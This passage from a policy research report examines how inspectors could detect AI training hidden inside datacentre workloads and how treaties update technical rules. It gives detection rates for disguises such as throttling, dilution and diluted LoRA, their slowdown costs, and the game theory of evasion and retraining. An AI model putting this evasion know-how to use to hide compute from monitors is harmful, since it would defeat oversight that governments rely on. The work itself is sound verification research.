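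Detection was measured in three ways. The original classifier was trained without any disguised workloads. One hardened classifier was trained on three of the four disguises and tested on the fourth. Another was trained on all four and tested on an AI model missing from its training data. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals across the 17 models.

| Disguise | Original | Hardened, unseen disguise | Hardened, unseen AI model |
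|---|---|---|---|
| Split updates | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Dilution | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an extra rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

New disguises caused the classifiers more trouble than new AI models did, at least for diluted LoRA. Inspectors with a limited budget would therefore gain more from looking for more disguises than from recording more models, though 17 models of moderate size are a narrow sample.

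The extra rule checks for a single physical trace of training, the brief drop in current during the optimiser update. If the classifier labels a recording as inference but the rule finds the drop, the label changes to training. This repair is attractive because every training run in the collection had to perform optimiser updates, and inspectors could add the rule without collecting many examples.

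The figure of 98% or more is weaker evidence than the rest of its column. Gargiulo and Kulp already knew which disguise was getting through when they wrote the rule, even though the forest had not been trained on it. They also set the rule's threshold at the lowest value that relabelled none of their permitted recordings, so it could not add false alarms on those recordings. The rule did add false alarms when they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others. The experiment stopped after the defender's move. An evader who knew about the rule would try to suppress the trace it detects, and nobody has measured how hard this would be or how much it would slow training.

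Hardening may also have made the classifier too prone to flag legitimate workloads, since it flagged all of Kimpson's prefill even though Gargiulo and Kulp's own inference recordings contain only prefill. A classifier that catches 98% of hidden training is of little use to inspectors if it also flags an ordinary service for customers.

### The price of a disguise

Every disguise in the September study slowed training. Gargiulo and Kulp report the loss for four models, where it ranged from 28.1% to 69.3% of an ordinary run's speed. A run that loses a share *p* of its speed needs 1/(1 − *p*) times as much time or as many chips, which is 1.4 to 3.3 times for these losses. A job that normally takes 1,000 chips 90 days would take them 125 to 293 days in disguise, and finishing in 90 days would take 1,390 to 3,260 chips.

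Diluted LoRA was the hardest disguise to detect and usually the slowest. It ran 62% to 69% slower than full training on three of the models and 34% slower on the fourth. LoRA without a disguise runs much faster than full training, so hiding it reduces its speed by more than these figures suggest. LoRA is mainly a way to adapt an existing model. A state that wanted to build a new one would have to hide full training, and the hardened classifier caught at least 99% of that.

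Most of these losses therefore come from disguises that failed. The loss from a disguise that beats both the hardened classifier and the extra rule is unknown. It could be larger, since the evader has more to hide, or smaller if the disguise is cleverer. The measured losses also include all the time spent on filler work, so an operator who could fill that time with real work for customers would lose less.

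*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tested eight ways of hiding training from its power-meter detector. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid more than a quarter of the five-minute stretches. This disguise left the chips running at full speed, but the model learned less from each unit of computation. In a small test with a model of 30 million parameters, the operator needed 93% to 267% more computation to train the model equally well. Careful retuning of the training reduced the 93% figure only to 81%.

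The version with the 93% overhead also disguised the runs better, hiding 73% of the five-minute stretches. Over a full day, the detector still flagged 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of about one innocent run in 1,000. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs, however, the evidence did not build up over time, so watching longer with the same test would not have caught them. An operator who knew the detector well could probably evade it more often than one time in eight by choosing a suitable kind of run.

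According to the paper, an operator can in principle always evade a power meter by scrambling the rhythm of training thoroughly enough. But in these experiments, disguises that slowed training more did not reliably hide more of it. One disguise in the simulation hid 24% of the stretches when it made training take 2.6 times as long, but only 12% when it made training take almost five times as long. In Rahman and Tajdari's study, one family of disguises left the chips idle for up to 95% of the time, which would make a run take up to 20 times as long. The classifier was not trained on that family and still caught 97.6% on average, although the average includes milder versions.

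Rahman and Tajdari conclude that these slowdowns make evasion unviable at the scale of the largest training runs. That is probably true for a company that competes on price, but they did not measure slowdowns at that scale, and a government may have different priorities. A state with 100,000 inspected chips that accepted the worst measured slowdown would still get the work of about 31,000 chips. Its programme would take about three times as long, which could matter a great deal if the treaty is meant to buy time, but much less if it is meant to prevent a particular model from ever existing.

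A power meter outside the GPU can reveal some of the evasions that GPU telemetry misses. Rahman and Tajdari put an inexpensive meter on the wall socket of a desktop computer during 49 of their workloads. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU reported. Under four of the disguises, the difference was 180 to 230 watts because the disguises kept the computer's main processor busy. Two of those four had hidden at least 40% of the training from the original telemetry classifier, so a wall meter could have helped to expose them. But the three disguises that hid best from that classifier were not among the four. Some evasions also call for a remedy other than retraining. Equipment that stores energy and smooths a facility's power draw, which an operator might install anyway to protect the grid, could flatten the signal at the facility's meter without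 slowing training. Inspectors would then have to move the meter closer to the chips.

### Whether the contest settles

Five rounds are too few to show whether the two sides would eventually reach a balance, in which the evader has no better disguise and the inspectors have no better classifier. A treaty that lasted 20 years and updated its classifier annually would have 20 rounds, against opponents with far more money than two researchers. Some theory exists for this kind of contest. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. For instance, a bank that judges a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Disguised training fits this description because each new classifier changes what evaders do, and therefore the data for the next one.

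In their model, someone deploys a classifier, collects the data that result, fits the best classifier to those data, deploys that, and so on. A classifier is stable if retraining on the data it provokes gives back the same classifier. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining is certain to reach a single stable classifier if

ε × β / γ < 1

Here ε is how far the data move when the classifier's parameters change by one unit. The loss measures how wrong the classifier is. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change, and γ is how sharply the loss curves upward around the best parameters. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable classifier by at most εβ/γ. If this product is one half and the first version is 8 units away, the next three versions are at most 4, 2 and 1 units away. If the product is 1 or more, the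 versions can swing back and forth forever.

Under this condition, retraining settles when evaders react mildly to each change and the data clearly determine the best classifier. A workload classifier probably does not meet the condition. Evaders react to whether an alarm goes off, so a slight change in a threshold can lead them to disguise an entire training run differently. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common wherever people act on a threshold. A forest of decision trees also lacks the smoothly curving loss that the theorem requires, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee disappears if any one of the conditions fails.

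An example with a single threshold, adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, shows how retraining can go wrong. Suppose hidden training can appear at either end of a scale from 0 to 1, and inspectors estimate where it will appear. The evader looks at the estimate and puts the training at 0 if the estimate is ½ or more, and at 1 otherwise. The inspectors retrain by moving their estimate to the best fit for their records. The table compares inspectors who keep only the latest record with inspectors who keep them all and use the average. Both start with an estimate of 1.

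| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest record only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All records | 1 | 0 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ | ⅖ | ½ | 3⁄7 |

Inspectors who keep only the latest record are wrong by the full length of the scale every time, and the evader needs only two disguises to keep their error that large. If inspectors keep every record, they settle close to ½ and are wrong by about half the scale, and the evader gains little by switching ends.

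The same thing could happen to a real workload classifier if inspectors discarded old recordings, perhaps to save space or because the evasions looked obsolete. Rahman and Tajdari's test of unseen evasions indicates how much detection could fall, since leaving a family out of the training data has the same effect as deleting its recordings. For the worst family, detection would drop from 100% to 42.6%. A state could then return to forgotten disguises, as the spammers returned to their old words. This would not work with 13 of the 20 families, because the classifier still caught at least 98% without having seen them. But inspectors could not safely delete even those families' recordings, because the classifier relies on other recordings to make up for the loss, and those might be deleted later.

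In these experiments, learning new evasions did not seem to make the hardened classifier forget old ones. It caught all the training in every evasion family for which it had examples. A treaty would therefore benefit from keeping an evasion archive, a permanent collection of recorded evasions, and retraining on all of it. The experiments covered only 20 families, so they do not show whether a classifier could handle several hundred without flagging a lot of permitted work.

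Inspectors could also pick at random each day from several approved versions of the classifier, so that an evader could not tailor its disguise to one of them. Farina and Perdomo proved that even when no single classifier is stable, a random choice among past versions can be. The versions must come from a learning method that, over time, does about as well as the best single classifier would have done on the same data. Retraining on all accumulated records meets this condition for some common loss functions.

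A stable classifier could still work badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model is also the worst one available. A treaty's classifier could similarly stop changing because retraining on inspectors' data no longer improved it, yet still miss a large share of training. The theory of Perdomo and colleagues also assumes that the same classifier always provokes the same response. A state that keeps inventing disguises violates that assumption, so the cycle of evasion and retraining could resume after years of stability.

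### Learning from attacks alone

Retraining after each discovered evasion is a reactive defence. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) showed that reactive defence can do almost as well as anticipating attacks, which security experts tend to regard as better. In the paper's model, a defender spreads a fixed budget over a system's weak points, and money spent on a point makes it more expensive to attack. The attacker sees this allocation and chooses a route. The defender then observes the route and shifts some of the budget towards the points along it. The defender starts without knowing the weak points or what the attacker wants.

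Over many attacks, the attacker's average profit approaches what it would have been against the best fixed defence, planned with full knowledge of the system. For *E* weak points that are all equally easy to defend, a budget *B* and *T* attacks, the extra profit per attack is at most

*B* × [√(ln *E* / 2*T*) + (ln *E* + 1) / *T*]

With 20 weak points, this comes to about 0.16 of the budget after 100 attacks and 0.04 after 1,000, but 1.35 times the budget after five. No defence can add more than the whole budget to an attacker's costs in this case, so after five attacks the theorem guarantees nothing. An email provider meets thousands of attacks a day and can rely on this kind of learning, but treaty inspectors might meet only one or two in a decade, which is far too few.

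Barth and colleagues warn defenders against overreacting to the latest attack, as the inspectors who kept only one record did. They recommend learning from all past attacks, with exponentially less weight on older ones. That suits a company whose attackers change often, but a state can wait ten years before reusing a disguise, so treaty inspectors should reduce the weight on old evasions very slowly, if at all.

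The result also depends on three conditions that would be hard to meet under a treaty. First, the defender must see every attack. Inspectors would not see a successful evasion, and staging their own evasions would only partly make up for that. Second, no single attack can be catastrophic. Barth and colleagues say that reactive defence is unsuitable where there may be no next round, and one hidden run that produced a dangerous model might be such a case. Third, the defender must be able to move its budget at once and without penalty. Rahman and Tajdari could retrain their classifier as soon as a disguise beat it, but inspectors would need the other treaty parties to accept the change.

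## How existing treaties change technical rules without renegotiation

Governments usually change a treaty by negotiating an amendment and then ratifying it at home. That can take years, and under some treaties a single government can block it. Treaties that depend on technical details therefore tend to have a quicker procedure for changing those details.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties, is the best test of such a procedure under strain. In 2019 the parties used the quicker procedure to add new nerve agents to the Convention's lists, even though Britain had accused Russia, also a party, of using one of them in an attempted murder in England.

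### Two ways to change the Chemical Weapons Convention

*Article XV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out both the slow and the quick procedure. The slow one, a formal amendment, begins when a party sends its text to the Director-General, the head of the OPCW, who circulates it. If at least a third of the parties say within 30 days that they want to consider it, a special conference meets and votes. The amendment passes only if a majority of all parties vote for it and none votes against. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it, and it comes into force 30 days after the last ratification. With 193 parties, that means at least 97 votes and 97 ratifications. Wide support can slow an amendment down, since every extra vote in favour adds another ratification to wait for.

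The quick procedure covers the annexes, which hold the lists of chemicals and the detailed inspection rules. It applies to changes "related only to matters of an administrative or technical nature", and works as follows:

1. Any party sends the proposed text to the Director-General, who passes it to all parties and to the Executive Council, the OPCW's 41-member governing body.
2. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the Director-General reports on its consequences for the Convention.
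3. Within 90 days of receiving it, the Council recommends that the parties adopt or reject it. The Council also considers whether the change really is administrative or technical.
4. The parties have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands, whether it was to adopt or to reject.
5. If any party objects, the Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all members, decides at its next session.
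6. An approved change comes into force for every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the Conference chooses a different period.

If nobody objects, the time limits add up to 360 days. No government has to ratify the change, and a government can opt out only by leaving the Convention. A single objection delays a proposal, but the Conference can still approve it, by two-thirds of the parties present and voting if it fails to reach consensus.

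Negotiators excluded some subjects from the quick procedure. These include challenge inspections, in which a party demands an inspection of a site in another party's territory at short notice, and the confidentiality rules that set general principles for handling secret information and protect sensitive installations during inspections. States evidently did not want inspectors' access widened or the protection of secrets weakened by a procedure that treats silence as consent. A classifier reading signals from a company's chips would raise both concerns.

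Before 2019, the parties had used the quick procedure twice, both times to loosen a rule. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Change to Section B of Part VI* describes a provision on transfers of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a poison, for medical or diagnostic purposes, which came into force on 31 October 1999. Governments did not have to ratify the change, but they still had to update their domestic law. The OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000) reported that Finland had timed its law to take effect on the same day, but that a number of other states were still amending theirs ten weeks later.

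The other change helped Libya, which joined the Convention in 2004 and wanted to turn a former chemical weapons plant into a factory for vaccines and medicines. The deadline for such conversions had passed in April 2003. According to the OPCW (2005), the Council recommended a new rule for late joiners on 14 October 2004, and it was in force by January. The 90 days allowed for objections ran until mid-January, which left no time for the usual 180-day wait. The procedure can therefore take little more than three months from the recommendation when nobody objects and the Council wants speed.

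### From the Salisbury attack to Schedule 1

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons. On 4 March 2018, an attacker in Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed. Nearly four months later, two people in nearby Amesbury came into contact with the same kind of agent in a discarded perfume bottle, and one died. Russia denied involvement.

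No Novichok was on the schedules at the time. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments had known about the agents by the 1990s but did not try to list them because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon. Using a Novichok was already illegal, because the Convention bans the use of any poison as a weapon. Listing the agents would oblige states to declare facilities that worked with them and to accept inspections there.

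Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two broad families of Novichoks. Six weeks later, Russia submitted a five-part proposal. Two parts were narrower versions of the Western families, and a third covered one more Novichok. The fourth covered carbamates, a different class of nerve agent that the United States had studied during the Cold War, and the fifth covered a group of chemicals that some sources had described as Novichoks. The dates below come mainly from the Conference's two decisions, as reprinted in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023).

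| Step | Western proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Executive Council | 14 January 2019, recommends adoption | 25 February 2019, does not recommend adoption |
| Objection | April 2019 | Within 90 days of the Council's outcome |
| Revised text | None | 24 September 2019, without the fifth part |
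| Conference adopts | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019 |
| Director-General notifies parties | 10 December 2019 | 10 December 2019 |
| Entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The OPCW's Director-General issued an evaluation of the Western proposal on day 59 of a possible 60, and the Executive Council made its recommendation on day 90 of 90. The OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019) records that the Council adopted the recommendation by consensus and that Russia "disassociated itself from the consensus", which put its disagreement on record without forcing a vote. Arms Control Today reported that Russia's mission in the Netherlands called the proposal politically motivated. In April, Russia lodged a formal objection.

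Russia's own proposal failed in the Council because members disagreed about whether the fifth part met the criteria for Schedule 1. An objection then sent that proposal to the Conference too, so the right to object can keep a failed proposal under consideration as well as delay a successful one. Russia then asked to merge the two texts. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, the Western sponsors refused, and Russia dropped the fifth part when it saw that other states would not support it.

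Richard Guthrie, who reported on the Conference for a coalition of non-governmental organisations, described the end of the dispute in CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). No delegation asked to speak, the Conference adopted both proposals with one fall of the gavel, and the delegates applauded.

The Western proposal took 600 days to come into force. Without Russia's objection, it would probably have done so about eight months earlier, in mid-October 2019. Much of the delay came from waiting for the next yearly Conference. In return, the parties got a longer list and the consent of the state they most needed to bind. But Costanzi and Koblentz name another Novichok family that neither proposal covered, and Russia's delegate Georgy Kalamanov told a conference in late 2018 that his country's experts had found nearly a thousand compounds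 worth considering (*Statement by Georgy V. Kalamanov*, 2019).

The 180-day wait gave governments time to prepare, but it also let them avoid declaring a facility by dismantling it before 7 June 2020. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that a month after Britain accused Russia of the attack, Russia announced the demolition of the Shikhany institute, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks were developed. If Russia finished the demolition before the deadline, it would not have had to declare the site.

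Some states also took longer than others to apply the new rules. Under Article XV the change bound every party on the same day, but the Canada Treaty Series gives 5 February 2021 as the date it came into force for Canada, eight months after the date in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). The OPCW issued separate guidance on what to declare and when to expect inspections (*Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections*, 2020).

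### The OPCW's library of chemical fingerprints

Inspectors identify a chemical by comparing measurements of a sample with reference measurements in the OPCW Central Analytical Database, so adding a chemical to a schedule is not enough for them to recognise it. The parties can add to this database without changing the Convention or its annexes, under a mechanism they agreed in 1997.

An expert panel, the Validation Group, evaluates each proposed entry. Governments nominate its members and must supply a CV confirming their expertise, but nominees need not work for an OPCW-designated laboratory (OPCW, 2025). The staff send the group the data at least six weeks before it meets, and for the March 2019 meeting the evaluators agreed to finish their reports two weeks in advance (OPCW, 2018).

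The group sends the entries it accepts to the Director-General, with a justification for each. The Director-General must circulate the list to all parties at least 30 days before the Council session that considers it, according to the OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Non-Scheduled Chemicals* (2025). Any party can ask for copies of the data and raise concerns before the session. No party did so in 2025, and the OPCW Council approved the list on 8 July. Parties can still raise concerns about an entry after approval. Removals go through the Council too, as the OPCW's *Lists of Approved Data Recommended for Removal* (2025) shows.

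The OPCW then certifies the new version of the database under a separate procedure, adopted in 2010. Version 28, which contains the entries approved in July 2025, came out on 19 January 2026 (OPCW, 2026). The Validation Group considered the entries in September 2024 and April 2025, so the release came nine to 16 months after its meetings. An uncontested change to the Convention's schedules takes about as long, although the 30 days' notice is the only part of the database process that resembles a diplomatic waiting period.

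Expert time seems to be in shorter supply than political agreement. In 2025, the Validation Group was working through about 350 sets of data that it had evaluated but that nobody had sent to the Council. The release notes for the 2026 version still list data on the chemicals added in 2019 among the updates. Eight of the 11 new mass-spectrometry entries in the 2025 list are for chemicals used to make Novichoks or formed during their production or breakdown. Inspectors need these entries because a cheat may have cleaned up the agent itself.

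The parties also limited how inspectors may use the library. Inspectors may use data on any scheduled chemical, but they need the inspected state's agreement to use data on an unscheduled one, even though the Council has approved the entry. Software on their equipment lets them select the permitted entries. A state with something to hide could refuse the entries most likely to expose it, though the refusal would look suspicious.

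### Quick procedures in five other treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten the limits on chemicals it already lists through a decision called an adjustment. The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the yearly meeting. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, which must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds all parties, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the United Nations circulates the decision.

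In September 2007, the parties to the Montreal Protocol used an adjustment to bring forward the final phase-out of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, by ten years. It came into force in May 2008. The parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, so their power to outvote a minority could only have had an effect as a threat.

Amendments to the 1960 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) needed explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, a process so slow that the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 never came into force. The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance for most of the technical annex, so governments now have to object if they want to stop a change.

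The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, circulates proposed amendments to SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers them. All parties to SOLAS can vote, and an amendment needs two-thirds of those present and voting. Governments then have two years to object, or a shorter period of at least one year if the committee chooses. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it comes into force six months later for everyone except the objectors. Such exceptions are tolerable in shipping because a ship from an objecting state still has to satisfy the ports it visits. Letting a party opt out of a method of detecting cheating would be much harder in an arms-control treaty.

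New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, let its Bilateral Consultative Commission change the treaty's protocol and annexes if the changes did "not affect substantive rights or obligations". Both governments had to agree, but neither had to ratify the changes. This allowed quick changes, but only while the two governments were cooperating. The commission was supposed to meet at least twice a year, but it had not met since October 2021 when Russia called off a session in Cairo the day before it was due to open on 29 November 2022. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty three months later.

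The Additional Protocol gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider powers to look for undeclared nuclear activity. Its two technical lists cover nuclear-related activities that states must declare and equipment whose export they must report. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can amend either list on the advice of an expert working group. Amendments take effect four months later, and states that have signed the protocol have no right to object or opt out, even if they have no seat on the Board. This is the shortest amendment route in any of the six treaties, but the Board appears never to have used it since approving the model text in 1997. Nuclear exporters have revised their own list of sensitive equipment several times in that period.

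The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty copies the Chemical Weapons Convention's quick procedure almost word for word, including the time limits of 60, 90, 90 and 180 days. The procedure covers the monitoring network, the confidence-building measures and two annexes, one of which lists the criteria for screening out earthquakes and other events unlikely to be nuclear tests. It does not cover the rules for on-site inspections. The treaty is not in force, so the parties have never used the procedure. However, the organisation preparing for the treaty has changed its detection software without using the procedure.

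| Treaty | Approval rule | Waiting time | Right to object | Use or deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Council recommendation, then no objection from any party | 90 days for objections, then normally 180 days | One objection sends the proposal to the Conference, which can approve it by two-thirds | Novichok agents, 600 days from proposal to entry into force |
| OPCW database | Council decision | 30 days' notice before the session | Any party can raise concerns, and an inspected state can refuse the use of data on unscheduled chemicals | Council approved new entries in July 2025 |
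| Montreal Protocol | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities of both groups of countries | Six months' notice, then normally six months | None after the decision | Faster HCFC phase-out, 2007 to 2008 |
| SOLAS | Two-thirds vote, then tacit acceptance | One to two years, then six months | Objectors can opt out, and enough of them can block | Security rules for ships and ports, 2002 to 2004 |
| New START | Agreement of both parties | None fixed | Either party can refuse | No meetings after October 2021 |
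| Additional Protocol | Decision of the IAEA Board | Four months | None | Apparently never used |
| Test-ban treaty | Same as the Chemical Weapons Convention | Same | Same | Never used, as the treaty is not in force |

### Disputes over what counts as technical

All six treaties allow only some changes through their quick procedures, but they draw the boundary differently. SOLAS and the Additional Protocol go by where a provision appears, so anything in the listed chapters or annexes can change quickly, however important it is. New START went by the effect of the change, so its commission could revise an inspection form but could not set a new limit on missiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the test-ban treaty apply both tests.

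A rule that specifies which parts of a treaty's text can be changed without renegotiation is easier to apply, but it lets large changes through. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the parties to SOLAS used tacit acceptance to require security plans and security officers for ships and ports. They adopted the rules in December 2002, and governments had to apply them from July 2004. Bringing forward the HCFC phase-out by a decade was also a large change, since whole industries had to change their equipment sooner. These procedures work for such changes because governments agreed in advance to be bound by a certain kind of decision.

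The Montreal Protocol controls only the chemicals on its lists. Adding one takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. From 2009, some parties proposed adding HFCs, which had replaced many of the older refrigerants. HFCs warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer, and India, China and others argued that HFCs belonged under the climate treaties. The supporters could have outvoted them, but the amendment would not have bound the opponents. The parties agreed to add HFCs in Kigali in October 2016, and the amendment came into force in January 2019.

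Testing the effect of a change leaves more room for argument, as a dispute under New START shows. The United States converted some submarine launch tubes and bombers so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons, and stopped counting them towards its limit of 800 launchers. In 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm that the conversions had worked, and said that the United States was therefore about 100 over the limit. The engineering question of how to disable a launch tube determined how many weapons each side could keep, and the two sides never settled it in the commission.

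Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if any party objects to the Council's view on whether a change is technical, the Conference decides the question and can do so by a two-thirds vote. When the Conference added the Novichoks, it expressly found that both proposals qualified as technical. The additions still created new duties, and on the day of the vote the Director-General referred to the obligations arising from them (OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions*, 2019). The change made for Libya altered a deadline that had legally barred states from converting their plants. A technical change under this Convention can therefore alter obligations. In practice, it is a change to the permitted parts of the annexes that nearly all parties can accept as routine.

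The most bitter disputes arose when a majority used neither the slow procedure nor the quick one. In June 2018, a special session of the Conference voted 82 to 24 to adopt a British proposal authorising the OPCW's staff to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks (The Express Tribune's *Russia 'does not recognise' extra powers to global chemical arms body*, 2018).

India voted against the decision, arguing that it was "tantamount to an amendment" because the Convention gave the staff no such role and the investigator would now also be the judge (Indian Embassy in the Netherlands' *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK*, 2018). The Russian Federation (2018) said that only an amendment under Article XV could create the power. Requiring an amendment would have given Russia a veto, since a single vote against defeats an amendment.

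Both sides had reasonable arguments. The Convention does not mention identifying perpetrators, and verifying declarations is a different job from assigning blame. However, the Conference has a general power to decide matters related to the Convention, and the decision did not require states to declare any new chemicals. No court ruled on the question. Russia and China proposed a working group to assess whether the decision was lawful, but the other parties rejected the proposal. Kalamanov then complained that the 2019 budget included an extra €2.4 million for an illegitimate purpose. The argument returned in November 2019, when the parties approved the Novichok listings without dissent but were heading for a roll-call vote on the next budget a day later.

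A majority of the Conference used its general power again on 1 December 2021, in a dispute over aerosols that act on the central nervous system. The Convention allows police to use some toxic chemicals. Russian special forces had used chemicals that act on the central nervous system to end a theatre siege in Moscow in 2002, and 125 people died from their effects. The Conference decided that using them as aerosols "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes" (OPCW, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, 2021). The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions (Arms Control Today, *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*).

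Supporters could say that the decision only clarified what the Convention already meant. Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS that the decision ran counter to the Convention and did not specify which of some 10,000 such substances it covered. For a state that had read the text differently, the decision was close to a new ban. The limits in Article XV, including the 90 days to object and the 180 days to prepare, did not apply because the majority was interpreting the Convention rather than changing its wording.

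## Writing an update clause for workload classifiers

The disputes over the Chemical Weapons Convention were mostly about whether a change was technical. The parties to an AI treaty could avoid some similar disputes by agreeing in advance which document each rule belongs in and who may change that document.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft of an AI treaty. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. In the draft, the United States and China form an Executive Council, which oversees a technical body that coordinates inspections. The technical body may change definitions and methods without amending the treaty, but each Council member can veto its decisions.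 The draft leaves much of the detail to annexes that have not yet been written.

### Three levels of text

For a workload classifier, the parties would need a treaty, a technical annex and an operating manual, each with its own procedure for changes.

The treaty would define what it prohibits and set out the inspected state's rights, including a limit on the information that may leave a building, a right to explain an alarm before anyone treats it as a violation, and a right to examine each version of the classifier. These terms should be the hardest to change because they are the bargain that legislatures would be approving. If the definition of training were in the manual, the technical body could extend the ban to work that no government had agreed to give up. A rival could try to remove the inspected state's rights if they were in the annex, where silence counts as consent to a change.

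The treaty should also give inspectors a recurring right to record new kinds of work. Scher and Thiergart point out that temporary access to an operator's code would provide correctly labelled data from the chips that inspectors monitor. If the treaty granted that access only once, the classifier would have no such data on kinds of permitted work introduced later.

The annex would list the signals that inspectors may collect, the maximum false-positive rate, the minimum detection rate and the test procedure. These determine how much trouble monitoring causes operators and how much cheating it uncovers, so governments should approve them, but chips change every few years and ratifying each revision would take too long. If the two rates were in the manual instead, inspectors tired of complaints from companies could lower the minimum detection rate without any government noticing. If the test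 procedure were in the manual, the people who built a classifier could choose a test that it would do well on.

The manual would hold the classifier's current version, threshold and examples, because inspectors would need to change these whenever they found an evasion. Putting them in the annex would slow every update. It would also expose them if governments circulated proposed changes to all parties, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An evader could then see which disguises the inspectors knew about and work on others.

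A change to the manual can put the classifier in breach of the annex. Suppose the annex requires the classifier to catch at least 90% of training in every family of the evasion archive, and inspectors discover a disguise that gets 94% of training past it. Once they add recordings of that disguise to the archive, the version in use no longer meets the annex, even though neither has changed. The annex should therefore let inspectors keep using the old version temporarily and set a date by which the evaluator must test a replacement. It also needs a rule for when no version can meet the limits on both missed training and false alarms, because a classifier that catches the new disguise may flag too much permitted work. Governments, rather than engineers, should then choose between more false alarms and more missed training.

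### Sorting changes by level

| Change | Usual level | When it needs a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| New examples | Manual | If inspectors would need access that the treaty does not give them |
| New threshold | Manual | If either rate would go outside the annex's limits |
| New feature, calculated from existing signals | Manual | If it could reveal protected information, such as which model a company runs |
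| New sensor | Annex | If it would record something that the treaty protects |
| New chip type | Manual, if existing sensors work on it | If inspectors need a different signal or new limits |
| New definition of training | Treaty | Always at the highest level |

Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to catch the drop in current during an optimiser update. Adding that rule would be a change to the manual, because they calculated it from recordings they already had. A network tap, which copies the data passing between chips, would need a change to the annex even if it served the same purpose, because it gives inspectors a new kind of information.

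Parties can reduce the number of changes by defining hardware by what it can do. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Chips that nobody has designed yet would therefore come under the treaty once an operator installed enough of them. The classifier might not work on them, but the parties would not have to negotiate over whether they counted.

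Their definition of a training run is broad for the same reason. It includes any process that optimises a model's parameters, and it names reinforcement learning and self-play. Inspectors must still decide how to label the hours of a reinforcement learning job that look like inference. A labelling decision in the manual could therefore change in practice what the treaty prohibits. The annex should contain the labelling rule for any kind of work that governments might reasonably label differently.

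The treaty could let its technical body adjust the cap on training computation within a range, say from 10^23 to 10^24 operations, and require an amendment for anything outside it. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and let the technical body revise that figure. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If so, a run at the cap could match one nine times as large from two years before. The cap would soon be too loose if only an amendment could change it, but officials free to set it at any level could ban nearly all training.

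The same draft would let the technical body limit how fast chips run and how much data they exchange, so that permitted inference is easier to distinguish from training. Such limits might defeat an evasion more reliably than retraining the classifier would. But they would also slow down honest operators, so they belong in the annex.

### When a new threshold changes an obligation

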